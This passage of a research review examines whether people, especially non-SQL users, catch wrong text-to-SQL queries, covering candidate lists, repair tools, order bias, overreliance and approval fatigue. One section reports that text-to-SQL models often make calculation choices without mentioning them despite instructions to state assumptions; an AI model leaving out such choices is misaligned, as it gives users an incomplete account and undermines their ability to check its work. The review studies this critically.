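| Medium | 65% | 80% | 91% |
| Hard | 43% | 73% | 92% |
| Extra hard | 36% | 47% | 69% |
| All | 59% | 75% | 88% |

The 75% accuracy matches that of Spider's original reference queries, which database experts wrote. The gain was small on easy questions, where Codex usually ranked the right query first if it generated one at all. It was largest on hard questions, where the list often contained a right query that Codex had not ranked first. On extra hard questions, the list contained a right query less often, and the students were less likely to find it when it did.

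When the right query was among the candidates, the process selected it 85% of the time (75 / 88), slightly more than the 80% in the study by Berant and colleagues. But the 85% figure combines several students' answers with the model's own ranking. The students' individual answers were right only 72% of the time, which is the more relevant figure for a manager who asks a question alone and has no colleagues to correct a mistake.

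Berant and colleagues also combined people's choices to retrain their parser, showing each question to three workers and keeping only the queries that at least two marked as correct. When trained on only 1,650 of these questions, the parser was right 49.8% of the time, compared with 41.8% when trained on the same questions with only their answers. With a full training set of 11,000 questions, the improvement was 2.1 percentage points. A company could use its employees' choices in the same way to improve the top query for later users.

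Examples also have drawbacks. Some students found the work boring, and a few questions required tiring calculations, such as adding 170,115 and 50,456. Others wasted time on vague questions, such as how many friends Kyle has when the table contains two students called Kyle. APEL always finishes with the most probable candidate, so it would have returned a wrong query for each of the 25% of questions it got wrong. It was built to label training data, and a version for the manager would need a way to end without an answer.

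Descriptions can also work better than examples. Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Choose, Don't Label*, present a system called Socrates that looks for a situation in which candidate programs behave differently and asks about it in words. For example, if a table has several rows for the same user, should the program return one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original row? Eighteen computer science students answered these questions and also worked through examples from older systems:

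| Task | Multiple-choice descriptions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Transforming tables | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| Transforming nested data (JSON) | 77.8% | 54.1% |
| Editing images | 88.2% | 57.9% |
| Searching images | 92.3% | 57.8% |
| All | 88.5% | 64.1% |

The overall difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001), but it doesn't show that Socrates would beat APEL. In the table tasks, students had to type the correct result for each example, whereas APEL lets people select it. The difference in accuracy was also smallest for the table tasks, which are the most similar to database queries.

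The percentages are for single answers, but Socrates needed an average of 4.4 questions to find the right program in the table tasks. If each answer is right 93.8% of the time and mistakes are independent, a user would get all of them right about 75% of the time. Barnaby and colleagues report that Socrates found the right program in all 157 test tasks, but a simulated user answered every question correctly in those tests.

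### Tests with newer models

No study with a 2025 or 2026 model appears to have counted how often people who don't know SQL pick the right query from a list of restatements. Recent studies come close. The eight people who tried the ARCS interface told Hu and colleagues that previews of the result tables helped them decide between options, but the researchers measured effort and confidence, not how often people chose correctly. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (Ipeirotis and Zheng, 2025) compared a language-model system with an ordinary SQL platform, not with a list of candidates.

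The closest recent test is the PleaSQLarify study by Chan and colleagues, which used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to generate the candidates. Seven of the 12 participants, who all knew some SQL, failed at least once to find their original interpretation. This result can't be compared directly with the 80% from 2018, because participants chose their own interpretation and the set sometimes didn't include the right query.

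Most participants narrowed the set of queries by answering the system's questions about clauses. Two mainly compared results, and others relied on results more as the queries became harder to read. Everyone checked the final query and its output before finishing. On a seven-point scale of effort, participants rated telling equivalent queries apart as harder by their clauses (4.67) than by their results (2.67). This suggests showing the manager the revenue beside each restatement, so they can see which choices change the figure.

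Other researchers leave the choice to a model. *Data-aware candidate selection in NL2SQL translation via small separating instances* (2026) proposes giving a model two candidates and a small extract of the real database on which they return different results. In one example, the queries differ only in whether a word in a Czech region's name is capitalized. A person reading two restatements would probably overlook the difference or not know which spelling the database uses, while a model can look it up in the extract. But the model can't learn from an extract of the `orders` table whether the manager wants refunds left out.

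## Do users notice and fix a wrong query?

Most systems show the user a single query, so there are no alternatives to compare it with. The user has to notice that the query is wrong and then fix it, and these are different skills. The manager might see that a restatement mentions the wrong date but have no way to change it, or might have a simple menu for changing the date but never notice that it is wrong. Most studies report only the share of tasks that ended with a correct query, which doesn't separate noticing from fixing.

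### Repairing queries that are always wrong

Ning, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, compared plain editing of the SQL with three tools for finding and fixing errors. They recruited 26 people from a university campus. Nine were new to SQL, ten had some knowledge of it and seven were experienced. The queries came from text-to-SQL models that had answered questions from the Spider benchmark, and the researchers used only queries that returned a wrong result. For each query, participants got one of the tools or none, at random:

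- DIY explains the query in steps, shows intermediate results and has menus for replacing parts such as a column.
- SQLVis draws the query as a graph of its tables and columns.
- MISP holds a conversation about the query.

MISP asks the user about the parts of a query that the model generated with low confidence, such as the choice of a particular column. Each answer makes some tokens more likely and others less, and the model then generates the query again. In the manager's case, MISP might ask whether the query should use `order_date`. If the manager says no, the model will probably switch to `ship_date`. But MISP doesn't ask about mistakes that the model made with high confidence.

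Participants could always edit the SQL by hand as well. They worked for 45 minutes and got through 22 queries on average:

| Tool | Right after repair | Right on hard queries | Time per right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain editing | 55% | 21% | 110 s |
| DIY | 56% | 36% | 111 s |
| SQLVis | 60% | 36% | 116 s |
| MISP | 53% | 29% | 129 s |

The differences in overall accuracy (p = 0.82) and in time (p = 0.52) could easily be due to chance. Most people got hard queries wrong whichever tool they had, with only 30% right overall. The tools slowed people down on easy queries, which took 32 seconds with plain editing and 56 to 96 seconds with the tools (p = 0.04).

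The tools may still help. Each condition covered about 140 queries, so the margin of error on a difference between two conditions is about 12 percentage points, and probably wider because each person supplied several of the queries. The researchers could easily have missed an increase in accuracy from 55% to 65%.

The accuracy figures also leave out the cases, fewer than 10%, in which a participant clicked "Next" without changing the query. Some of these people had probably given up, but others may have thought the query was right, which is the mistake the manager needs to avoid. The figures therefore mainly measure how well participants repaired queries. Participants also had little reason to think any query was right, since the tutorial taught them to fix errors and every query contained one.

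Ning and colleagues counted a query as plain editing when the participant ignored the tool provided. Experienced participants ignored DIY 47% of the time and SQLVis 57% of the time, compared with 14% and 12% for novices. The plain editing results therefore include extra queries from experienced participants, some of whom skipped the tools because they could see the error at a glance. This probably makes plain editing look better than it was.

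It is also unclear which errors people find hardest. Ning and colleagues write that participants did better on self-contained errors, such as a wrong value in a condition, than on errors involving several database tables. But they report 61% accuracy for wrong values in one results table and 33% in another, and don't explain the difference.

Thirteen participants ranked DIY most useful and none ranked it last, whereas 16 ranked MISP last. Most found DIY helpful for spotting errors, but half did not find it useful for fixing them. Its menus could replace a column but not add a missing condition, so the manager could have used them to change the date but not to exclude refunds. MISP sometimes introduced new errors. When one participant asked it to change a column in the `SELECT` clause, it also changed the join.

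### Editing the explanation instead of the SQL

SQLucid lets people repair a query by rewriting its plain-language explanation, which suits users who can't write SQL. Tian and colleagues compared it with DIY and MISP, giving all three tools the same text-to-SQL model and a similar appearance. The 30 participants were university students, half of whom had never used SQL. They had ten minutes with each tool to work on eight Spider tasks, and could skip any they found too hard. On average, the eight tasks ended like this:

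| Tool | Right | Wrong | Skipped | Not reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQLucid | 5.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| DIY | 3.5 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| MISP | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The paper's headline figures cover only completed tasks, of which users got 85% right with SQLucid, 67% with DIY and 56% with MISP. They therefore finished with a wrong query in 33% of completed tasks with DIY and 44% with MISP. Of all eight tasks, users got about 70% right with SQLucid, 43% with DIY and 20% with MISP.

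The first query was right 48% of the time for SQLucid and DIY, and 51% of the time for MISP. If these percentages refer to the tasks that participants started, MISP's users ended up with the right query in only about 36% of them. They would have got more right answers by accepting every first query, but also more wrong ones (49% instead of 31%). DIY's users raised the share of right queries from 48% to 56%, and SQLucid's users raised it from 48% to 81%.

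It is harder to tell how many errors SQLucid's users noticed. Tian and colleagues report that the first query was right in 48% of tasks and participants left it alone. In 47%, it was wrong and took 1.8 edits on average to fix. In the remaining 5%, participants rephrased the question or skipped the task. Taken literally, these figures mean that nobody accepted a wrong first query or changed a right one. But 15% of completed tasks ended with a wrong query, so either all of those were failed repairs or the summary leaves out errors that participants missed. The second seems more likely to me, since the first would mean participants noticed every error, but the paper doesn't count failed repairs and missed errors separately.

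SQL knowledge made little difference with SQLucid. People who had never used SQL got 5.4 of the eight tasks right on average, compared with 5.9 for experts (p = 0.88). This is encouraging for the manager, although only five of the participants were experts.

To find out how much SQLucid's highlights and step results help, Tian and colleagues had eight more people use versions without one or both of them:

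| Version of SQLucid | Tasks completed (of 8) | Right among completed |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 4.9 | 81.6% |
| Text and highlights | 5.5 | 83.1% |
| Text and step results | 5.9 | 83.5% |
| All features | 6.4 | 84.3% |

People completed more tasks with the extra features, but their accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 84.3%, a difference of about one task for the whole group. Most of the accuracy seems to come from reading and editing the text.

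The results for STEPS, which has editable explanations but neither of the extra features, fit this. In a study with 24 people, Tian and colleagues found that STEPS users completed 6.7 of eight tasks and got 86% of those right, compared with 68% for DIY and 57% for MISP. These figures are almost identical to those in the SQLucid study, but they are not independent confirmation, because much the same group ran both studies with the same time limit and the same two rival tools. STEPS users also completed more tasks than people with the full version of SQLucid, which casts some doubt on the gain in speed from the extra features.

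Even someone who knows SQLucid well can make mistakes with it. SQLucid's first author used it for 100 tasks and got 89% right, averaging 1.9 minutes per task. Five of the failures were misunderstandings. In one, the query looked for people whose citizenship was "French", but the database stores it as "France". An explanation of that query would be accurate, and a reader who hadn't looked at the data would see nothing wrong.

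### Sample data and colours

Narechania and colleagues tested the original version of DIY on 12 people in an exploratory study of how people check a query. Participants went through the steps and edited the sample data to see what would happen, but some had trouble following the explanations of joins. The study did not report times or success rates, and without success rates there is no way to tell whether the versions of DIY that other researchers rebuilt for their comparisons work as well as the original.

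*Building Interactive Text-to-SQL Systems* (Koops, 2022), a master's thesis written with the bank ING, tested a simpler aid. Half the participants saw colours that linked words in their question to columns in the answer. The colours helped only with queries that return several columns without calculating anything, although Koops had expected them to make people faster and more accurate in general. The manager's question needs a different kind of query, one that calculates a single sum.

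Koops tested an explanation because, in an earlier survey of 242 people, those who worked in banking preferred an explained answer to a more accurate system, though other groups did not. The survey result was exploratory, but together with the experiment it suggests that people may want an explanation even when it does little to improve their decisions.

### Generated SQL compared with handwritten SQL

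Ipeirotis and Zheng recruited 20 analysts and graduate students who knew SQL and so could read the queries themselves. They randomly assigned half to a commercial text-to-SQL system that used GPT-4o. The other half wrote their own SQL in Snowflake, a database platform. Everyone answered the same 12 questions from the BIRD benchmark. People with the text-to-SQL system could see the generated query, edit it, ask for another or request changes in a chat.

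People who used generated SQL were 31% faster per question (p = 0.03), but got only 46% of the answers right, compared with 64% for those who wrote SQL by hand. The difference of 18 percentage points is not statistically significant (p = 0.08; 95% confidence interval from 39 points worse to 2 points better). In one session, the system timed out on 11 of the 12 questions. Without that session, the difference is 14 points (p = 0.14). Because the faster group made more mistakes, both groups produced about the same number of right answers per hour: 4.6 with generated SQL and 4.2 without.

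Anyone who has seen the first version of the paper, from 2025, may remember the opposite result for accuracy. Ipeirotis and Zheng could not trace the earlier figures to graded answers, so they ran every submitted query again and rebuilt the analysis from the raw data. The revised version also breaks down the answers by the kind of failure:

| Outcome | Generated SQL | Handwritten SQL |
|---|---|---|
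| Right | 55 | 77 |
| Wrong but plausible | 34 | 26 |
| Empty result | 5 | 2 |
| Error message | 11 | 12 |
| No answer | 11 | 1 |
| Could not be classified | 4 | 2 |

Silent errors made up 28% of the answers with generated SQL and 22% with handwritten SQL. The difference is only eight answers, which is weak evidence that generated SQL leads to more silent errors. The study is better evidence that checking doesn't eliminate them, since they occurred even though participants knew SQL, could see the query, and had a hint for every question that named the columns to use.

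One question asked how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten people who had generated SQL submitted a query that matched "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted people with the surname Adams, such as Douglas Adams, and returned 39 instead of 21. A count of 39 is believable, and a restatement such as "count the authors whose name contains Adam" would sound right to most people.

Participants' comments while working were a poor guide to whether they had the right answer. Only 11 recordings were clear enough to analyse, four of them from people with generated SQL. People in that group were right on 57% of the tasks where they said something positive and 38% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.43). Those who wrote SQL by hand were right on 65% and 67%, respectively. Expressions of confusion were a better guide. People with generated SQL were right on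 31% of the tasks where they sounded confused and 67% of the others, while those who wrote SQL by hand were right on 57% and 88%.

The share of wrong queries that participants caught is unknown because the system didn't record the first query it generated for each question. Participants may have caught none of the plausible errors if 34 of the first queries contained them, or more than half if 80 did. Everyone also received a fixed $100, so there was no penalty for carelessness. That may have mattered more for the group with generated SQL, because accepting a finished query is easier than abandoning one that is half written.

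### Debugging with ChatGPT

In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 16 people access to ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, which are newer than GPT-4o. Half the participants had less than a year's experience with SQL. Each person had up to four faulty queries to repair, with 20 minutes for each. They could use ChatGPT and a search engine for three of the queries, but only the search engine for the fourth.

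All the queries ran normally. In one task, a company wanted to find customers who had only ever visited petrol stations that stock their preferred product. The query instead returned every customer who had visited at least one such station.

| Outcome | With ChatGPT | Search engine only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished, right | 23 | 1 |
| Finished, wrong | 9 | 4 |
| Gave up or ran out of time | 11 | 11 |
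| All attempts | 43 | 16 |

People finished far more tasks with ChatGPT, but Sullivan and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory because there were so few attempts without it. Overall, 13 of the 37 finished queries were still wrong, even though everyone knew the original query contained an error.

Participants spent a median of 1.3 minutes checking their repairs, compared with 5.5 minutes understanding the task and the original query. In 29% of attempts they never checked a repair, usually because they had run out of time or given up. Three times, they submitted a repair without checking it.

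The models did better alone. When Sullivan and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the task and the faulty query, it produced the right result in 39 of 40 runs. GPT-5.5 did so in all 30 runs on three tasks but in none of the 10 runs on the fourth. That task involved bonus points that customers collect over consecutive months, and GPT-5.5 seems to have handled gaps in the monthly records differently from the reference query. This may be an ambiguity in the task rather than a mistake by the model, and a stronger model can't resolve that ambiguity without knowing what the company means.

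People with ChatGPT got only 23 of 43 tasks right, partly because they often didn't give it the information it needed. Of the 60 prompts that contained or referred to SQL, 33 included neither the task description nor the database structure. Without the task description, a model can explain a query but can't determine whether it answers the question. Some participants withheld information on purpose, because they wanted a hint instead of a solution or worried that the task description would influence how the model read the query. Only about a quarter of all prompts asked the model to find or fix the error, or do another large part of the work.

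### Why the results conflict

The main disagreement is between Ning and colleagues, who found no clear benefit from three tools, and the SQLucid and STEPS studies, which found large ones. The studies were set up very differently:

| Study | People | First query wrong | Time | Ways to repair the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues | 26 | always | 45 minutes in total | edit the SQL or use the tool |
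| Tian and colleagues (SQLucid) | 30 | about half the time | 10 minutes for 8 tasks | use the tool |
| Ipeirotis and Zheng | 20 | unknown | no strict limit | edit the SQL or ask the system |
| Sullivan and colleagues | 16 | always | 20 minutes per query | edit the SQL, usually with ChatGPT |

SQLucid's 85% includes queries that were right from the start, but the 53–60% in the study by Ning and colleagues excludes them. For a fairer comparison, suppose that 48% of the first queries in SQLucid's completed tasks were right and that no user made a right query wrong. Users would then have fixed (85 − 48) / 52, or about 71%, of the wrong ones. This is still better than the 55% for plain editing in the other study, but the lead shrinks from 30 percentage points to 16. The true figure may be lower than 71%, because people were probably more likely to skip a task when the first query was wrong.

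The same calculation gives about 37% for DIY and 10% for MISP, far below the 56% and 53% that Ning and colleagues found for the same tools. Their participants could fall back on editing the SQL, and most knew how. In the SQLucid study, half the people had never used SQL and depended on what the tool let them change.

In the STEPS paper, Tian and colleagues simulated a user who notices every error. The model's queries matched the reference 57.6% of the time before correction. The simulated user raised this to only 64.7% with DIY and 64.4% with MISP, but to 97.9% with STEPS. Even someone who spotted every mistake could not have fixed most of them with DIY's menus or MISP's questions, so the poor results for those two tools are weak evidence that people failed to notice the errors.

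Time limits also disadvantage slow tools. The SQLucid study allowed 75 seconds per task, and MISP's users ran out of time before reaching, on average, 3.5 of their eight tasks. Participants in the study by Ning and colleagues took about two minutes per query and could keep starting new ones until their 45 minutes ran out.

The people who designed SQLucid and STEPS also tested them. They took some care to be fair, for example by giving the rival tools a similar appearance. But they also chose the tasks and wrote the tutorials. In the STEPS study, the tutorial for STEPS lasted six minutes, compared with three for MISP and two for DIY, which they explain by its larger number of features. Ning and colleagues, some of whom also worked on STEPS and SQLucid, had no tool of their own in their comparison. An independent test of SQLucid would show how much of its lead remains.

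### Measuring what people catch

None of these studies measured both how often users catch wrong queries and how often they reject right ones, on a realistic mix of the two. Both figures are needed because a user could catch every wrong query by rejecting all queries, or avoid rejecting any right ones by accepting all queries. In the studies by Ning and colleagues and by Sullivan and colleagues, every query was wrong, so users could reject everything without making a mistake.

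The mix matters as well. Suppose users catch 80% of wrong queries and reject 10% of right ones. For every 100 queries, the results would be:

| Result | Half the queries wrong | One in ten wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong query caught | 40 | 8 |
| Wrong query accepted | 10 | 2 |
| Right query rejected | 5 | 9 |

With the more accurate system, 9 of the 17 queries that users reject are correct, even though the users are just as good at checking. In practice they might check less well, since people who rarely see an error may stop looking for one.

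Ipeirotis and Zheng propose a test with seeded errors. Researchers would plant wrong queries that run normally and record how often people catch them before accepting the answer. Ipeirotis and Zheng also suggest comparing people who can see the SQL with people who can't, and repeating the test with people who don't know SQL. They leave the details open, but a version for the manager could work like this:

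1. Give participants a page about the company which explains that revenue goes by ship date and leaves out refunds. Without such a rule, nobody could tell whether a participant had missed an error or had simply understood the question differently.
2. Prepare a right query and several wrong ones for each question. A wrong query might use the order date, include refunds, leave out the end of the year or count an order twice because of a join.
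3. Show each participant one query per question, with its restatement and result. Choose the wrong ones at random, about as often as the real system makes mistakes, and don't reveal how many there are.
4. Ask participants to accept or reject the query and to say how sure they are, before they can change anything.
5. Ask those who reject it to point out the error, and then let them repair it.

The fourth step distinguishes noticing an error from fixing it. The fifth shows whether people found the planted error or rejected the query for some other reason. The rule about refunds should be on a separate page from the question, because a question that mentions refunds would remind people to look for them.

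The test also works for a list of candidates if researchers sometimes remove the right query, making None the correct response. Berant and colleagues' workers chose None 77% of the time when it was correct, but the parser failed so often that they had plenty of practice at rejecting its queries.

A realistic test needs many participants, which may be why researchers prefer to show only wrong queries. If one query in ten is wrong, a person who judges 20 queries sees two wrong ones on average. Twenty people would make only 40 judgements of wrong queries, and a catch rate of 70% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. With 100 people, the margin would be about six points.

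## Why do people accept a wrong query that has been explained to them?

Two studies found that people accepted wrong queries that had been explained to them, but neither established why. SQLucid's users had a step-by-step explanation, yet 15% of the tasks they completed ended with a wrong query. In the study by Berant and colleagues, every candidate query came with a restatement, and workers still chose a wrong one in roughly 10 to 17% of cases.

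There are four likely causes. People may favour the first item on a list, trust a system's advice too readily, stop reading after many similar requests, or know too little about the data to notice that something is missing. Most of the evidence comes from other tasks, such as web search and programming.

### The first item on the list

The best evidence on order comes from web search. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, had students answer ten questions with Google and secretly changed the order of the results. Some students saw the original order, some saw the top two links swapped, and some saw the whole page reversed. Other people judged how relevant each link looked. This table combines the original and swapped pages and counts the cases in which a student clicked only one of the top two links:

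| More relevant link | Clicked the first | Clicked the second |
|---|---|---|
| The first | 34 | 2 |
| The second | 15 | 9 |
| Equally relevant | 20 | 4 |

Students chose the better link in 34 of 36 cases when it came first, but in only 9 of 24 when it came second. They probably saw it even when it came second, because eye tracking in an earlier part of the study showed that people looked at the top two links about equally often. But the sample was small, with usable eye-tracking data from only 11 students in these two groups.

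Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, repeated a version of the experiment from *In Google we trust*, by Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues. Their 25 German students gave Google's top result about 80% of first clicks when it was shown first, 55% when it was second and 50% when it was last. Being shown first helped a result, but relevance predicted clicks much better than position did.

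List order may affect what people look at more than what they believe. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) found that the odds of a click on an accurate result fell by about 16% with each step down the list, but people did not rate lower results as less trustworthy. A manager who reads all four restatements may therefore judge them fairly, whatever their order.

Tests with lists of model outputs are harder to interpret. In *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input* (2021), 156 people wrote emails with the help of a language model. When the model offered six phrases, they selected the first one 5.8% of the time and the sixth one 1.6%. However, the phrases were listed in order of likelihood, so people may have selected the first one more often because it was the best.

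Order matters less when people compare two outputs and have no reason to think one ranks higher. Human judges in *PARIKSHA* (2024) gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time when the two answers were swapped. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a 5.1% difference in favour of the second answer, perhaps partly because stronger models wrote more of the second answers.

People may assume a list is ranked even if nobody has told them so. *Grounded Copilot* (2022), a study of programmers using an AI assistant, describes a participant who believed the top suggestion had to be the closest to what they wanted.

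Berant and colleagues shuffled their candidates, so their results don't show how people would do with a ranked list. No study appears to have compared the two for database queries, but the manager's question shows what is at stake. Suppose the system gives readings A to D probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Suppose also that the manager takes the first option without reading the rest 20% of the time, and otherwise chooses correctly:

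| Display | Right if the manager means A | Right if they mean D | Right on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked by probability | 100% | 80% | 88% |
| Shuffled | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The ranked list does better on average because a careless choice is more likely to be right. But it does worse for a manager who means an unusual reading, who is also the person who most needs the list. Shuffling makes more sense in an experiment, where careless choices shouldn't count as successful checks. Shuffling might also encourage people to read every option if they know the order means nothing, and that would change the figures in the table.

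A third option is to arrange the readings by meaning, with no ranking at all:

| | Refunds counted | Refunds left out |
|---|---|---|
| **By order date** | 350 | 300 |
| **By ship date** | 230 | 180 |

The manager finds the right row and column instead of reading down a list. The top left cell may still attract more attention than the others, and the layout works only for questions with two ambiguities. But the layout stays the same every time, so a regular user can learn it, unlike the order of a shuffled list.

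Common design advice favours speed over checking. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends listing the most likely option first and, where it makes sense, selecting it in advance so that people can finish "without reading through every option". This is reasonable for choosing a film, but it defeats the purpose of having users check a query. In the extreme case, the user treats the algorithm's ranking as the truth. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023) proves, for a standard model of noisy rankings, that such a person always makes a less accurate final choice than the algorithm would alone, because they add mistakes but no information of their own.

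### Trust in the system's advice

When users see only one restated query, the order of options can't influence them, but they may still accept a wrong query because they trust the system. *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate. It divides the remedies into those that help people understand the system and how reliable it is, for example through explanations, and those that get people to consider the evidence for themselves.

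Explanations can increase agreement without helping people find errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared AI advice with and without an explanation in plain language:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 69.9% | 74.6% (p = 0.007) |
| Overrode wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% (p = 0.52) |

With explanations, people made better decisions overall, but only because they followed more of the correct advice. The confidence interval for the share of wrong advice they overrode runs from about 32% to 44%, so the experiment can't rule out a small effect in either direction. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

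For the manager, the equivalent would be approving more correct queries after reading the restatements but still accepting most of the wrong ones. However, this kind of explanation usually gives reasons for the advice, while a restatement describes what the query does, so the manager can compare it with what they wanted. That should make errors easier to find, but these experiments don't test whether it does.

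Another experiment, *AI Knows Best?* (2025), had tutors and online workers make decisions about tutoring. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who saw it made more mistakes than people who had no suggestion, whether the suggestion came alone, with a text explanation or with highlighted passages.

Asking people to choose an answer before they see the advice might help, because they can then compare the two. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and could then switch. When the suggestion was wrong and came with a text explanation, people with no experience of AI switched to it 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with experience. The experienced group switched 51.1% of the time when their own choice was wrong and the AI was right, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent.

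Choosing first didn't protect the inexperienced group. It is unclear whether choosing first helped at all, because everyone did so and there was no comparison group.

The manager could write down which orders should count before reading any restatement. If they wrote "shipped in 2025, no refunds", a restatement that mentioned the order date would conflict with what they wrote. But a manager who had never thought about the two dates would probably write "all sales in 2025", which fits every reading.

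### Too many requests

People who approve one harmless request after another may stop reading them. The best recent figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask users to approve a command before it runs. Users approve 97% of these permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

People who approve 97% of commands could still be reviewing them carefully, since a perfect reviewer would do the same if only three commands in a hundred deserved rejection. So Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. During each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while an automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

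Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Repetition could have caused the drop, but so could differences between the testers, because each saw only one dangerous command. Those who went through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. Repetition also can't explain most of the failures, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

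Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with the automatic check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not harm their own projects. A manager who has to defend a revenue figure has more reason to read carefully. But the commands were clearly dangerous, while a restatement with the wrong date looks normal.

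Anthropic reports that 62% of users have avoided some permission prompts, either by using a mode that skips them or by clicking "don't ask again" for a common type of command. Employees asked to approve every query might look for a similar shortcut.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, a much higher rate than for commands. This doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully, because plans may need changing more often. But a plan, like a restatement, describes what the user is about to get, and it comes up less often than a request to run a command. The figure is therefore some reason to think that people won't approve every restatement automatically, provided they don't see too many.

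### Not knowing what is missing

Even a careful reader can't notice that a condition is missing if they don't know the query could include it. A manager who has never seen the `orders` table may assume that the company records refunds somewhere else, so the restatement of reading A, "the total amount of orders placed in 2025", would seem complete to them.

This cause has more direct evidence from databases, though most of it concerns what systems leave unsaid. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, give the example of a request for the average rental price per day of films with a given rating. Suppose one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days. There are two ways to calculate the average:

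- Work out each film's daily price and take the average: ($3 + $1) / 2 = $2.00.
- Divide the average price by the average number of days: $6 / 4 = $1.50.

Both methods fit the request. All four models that Xu and colleagues tested used the first method. Only two mentioned that there was a choice, and only one of those also gave the second method's answer. A restatement such as "the average rental price per day" would be accurate for both queries, so a user who hadn't thought of the second method would have no reason to object.

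Across 204 such tests, the models mentioned the choice in only 38–70% of cases, depending on the model, although their instructions told them to state their assumptions and offer alternatives. When asked directly for whichever of the two readings they had left out, they wrote the right query in 72–94% of cases, so the omission was rarely because the alternative was too difficult.

The tests cover only choices about calculation, and Xu and colleagues looked for choices that had caused trouble on existing benchmarks. The percentages therefore don't show how often a typical question has this problem. But the manager's question about refunds also involves a choice about what goes into a figure.

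Knowing the subject only partly helps people resist bad advice. In *AI Knows Best?*, tutors who saw a wrong answer from the AI without an explanation made the wrong decision 66.0% of the time, compared with 75.5% for online workers (p = 0.03). When the AI explained its reasoning in text, the difference between the groups was no longer significant. The manager may know the business and still accept a wrong query if they don't know how the company stores its data. *Query Carefully* (2025), on a medical database, points out that users of conversational systems have to identify the relevant columns themselves or get notes on what the columns contain.

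### Why a rival reading may help

The manager can learn about the refunds from a second restatement. Suppose the system shows two readings:

> The total amount of orders placed in 2025, including refunded orders: **350**
>
> The total amount of orders placed in 2025, leaving out refunded orders: **300**

Together, the restatements show that the table includes refunded orders and that these change the figure by 50. The manager no longer has to know how the table works, but still has to know which figure the company wants.

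Showing a second interpretation of the question may also make people less trusting. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. It also cites earlier findings that inconsistencies between several answers can have a similar effect. Users who see two different revenue figures for the same question can easily tell that they have a decision to make.

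The closest test with database queries is the PleaSQLarify study, in which four of the 12 participants noticed an ambiguity only when they saw the alternatives. Chan and colleagues also asked participants to compare the system with ordinary use of a language model, and the participants gave it 5.92 out of 7 for helping them recognise and explore different interpretations. But the participants, who all knew some SQL, based the comparison on past experience rather than on using a second system in the study.

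In Li and Jagadish's study of NaLIR, users made fewer silent errors when they could choose between interpretations, but the version without choices showed no interpretations at all. The improvement could therefore have come from reading any explanation rather than from seeing alternatives.

In *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (2022), people labelling images who saw a list of possible labels were about as accurate as those who saw only the most likely one, but they trusted the model more. If the same happened with queries, a list would make the manager more confident without making them right more often.

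The length of the list may matter too. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) tested 450 people on three tasks. They were mostly more accurate with a fixed-length list than with no list, and more accurate still with lists that were longer when the model was less certain, although both kinds of list contained the right answer equally often. This is a reason to show the manager one restatement for a clear question and several for an ambiguous one.

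Showing several readings can also falsely reassure users if the readings share a mistake. Participants in *Grounded Copilot* were more confident in a piece of code when it appeared in several suggestions. If the system shows readings A and B but not C or D, both restatements mention the order date, and the manager may take this as confirmation that the order date is correct. Comparing the two also draws the manager's attention to refunds and away from the date.

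A list may also lead people to choose a query when they should choose None. In *PARIKSHA*, human judges preferred one of two answers in 53% of cases where both contained made-up information. Preferring the better of two bad answers isn't the same as approving it, but a manager who has to pick from a list could easily confuse the two.

No study appears to have isolated the effect of a rival reading on people who don't know SQL. A simple test would give three groups the same wrong query. The first group would see only a restatement of it, the second would also see a rival reading, and the third would see the extra words "including refunded orders" without the rival, to separate the two effects. If the third group caught the error as often as the second, a more explicit restatement would be enough and the manager wouldn't need a list.

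## When should a system stop and ask?

Checking a query takes time, and people who get too many requests may stop reading them, so a system has to choose when to ask. It can ask before a query runs, or run the query and ask before anyone relies on the result. The choice depends mainly on whether the query only reads data or also changes it.

Because the four candidate queries for the manager's question only read data, the system can run them all and show each revenue figure beside its restatement for the manager to compare. A wrong figure does no harm until someone uses it, so the check can wait until the manager copies a figure into a report or saves a query to run every month.

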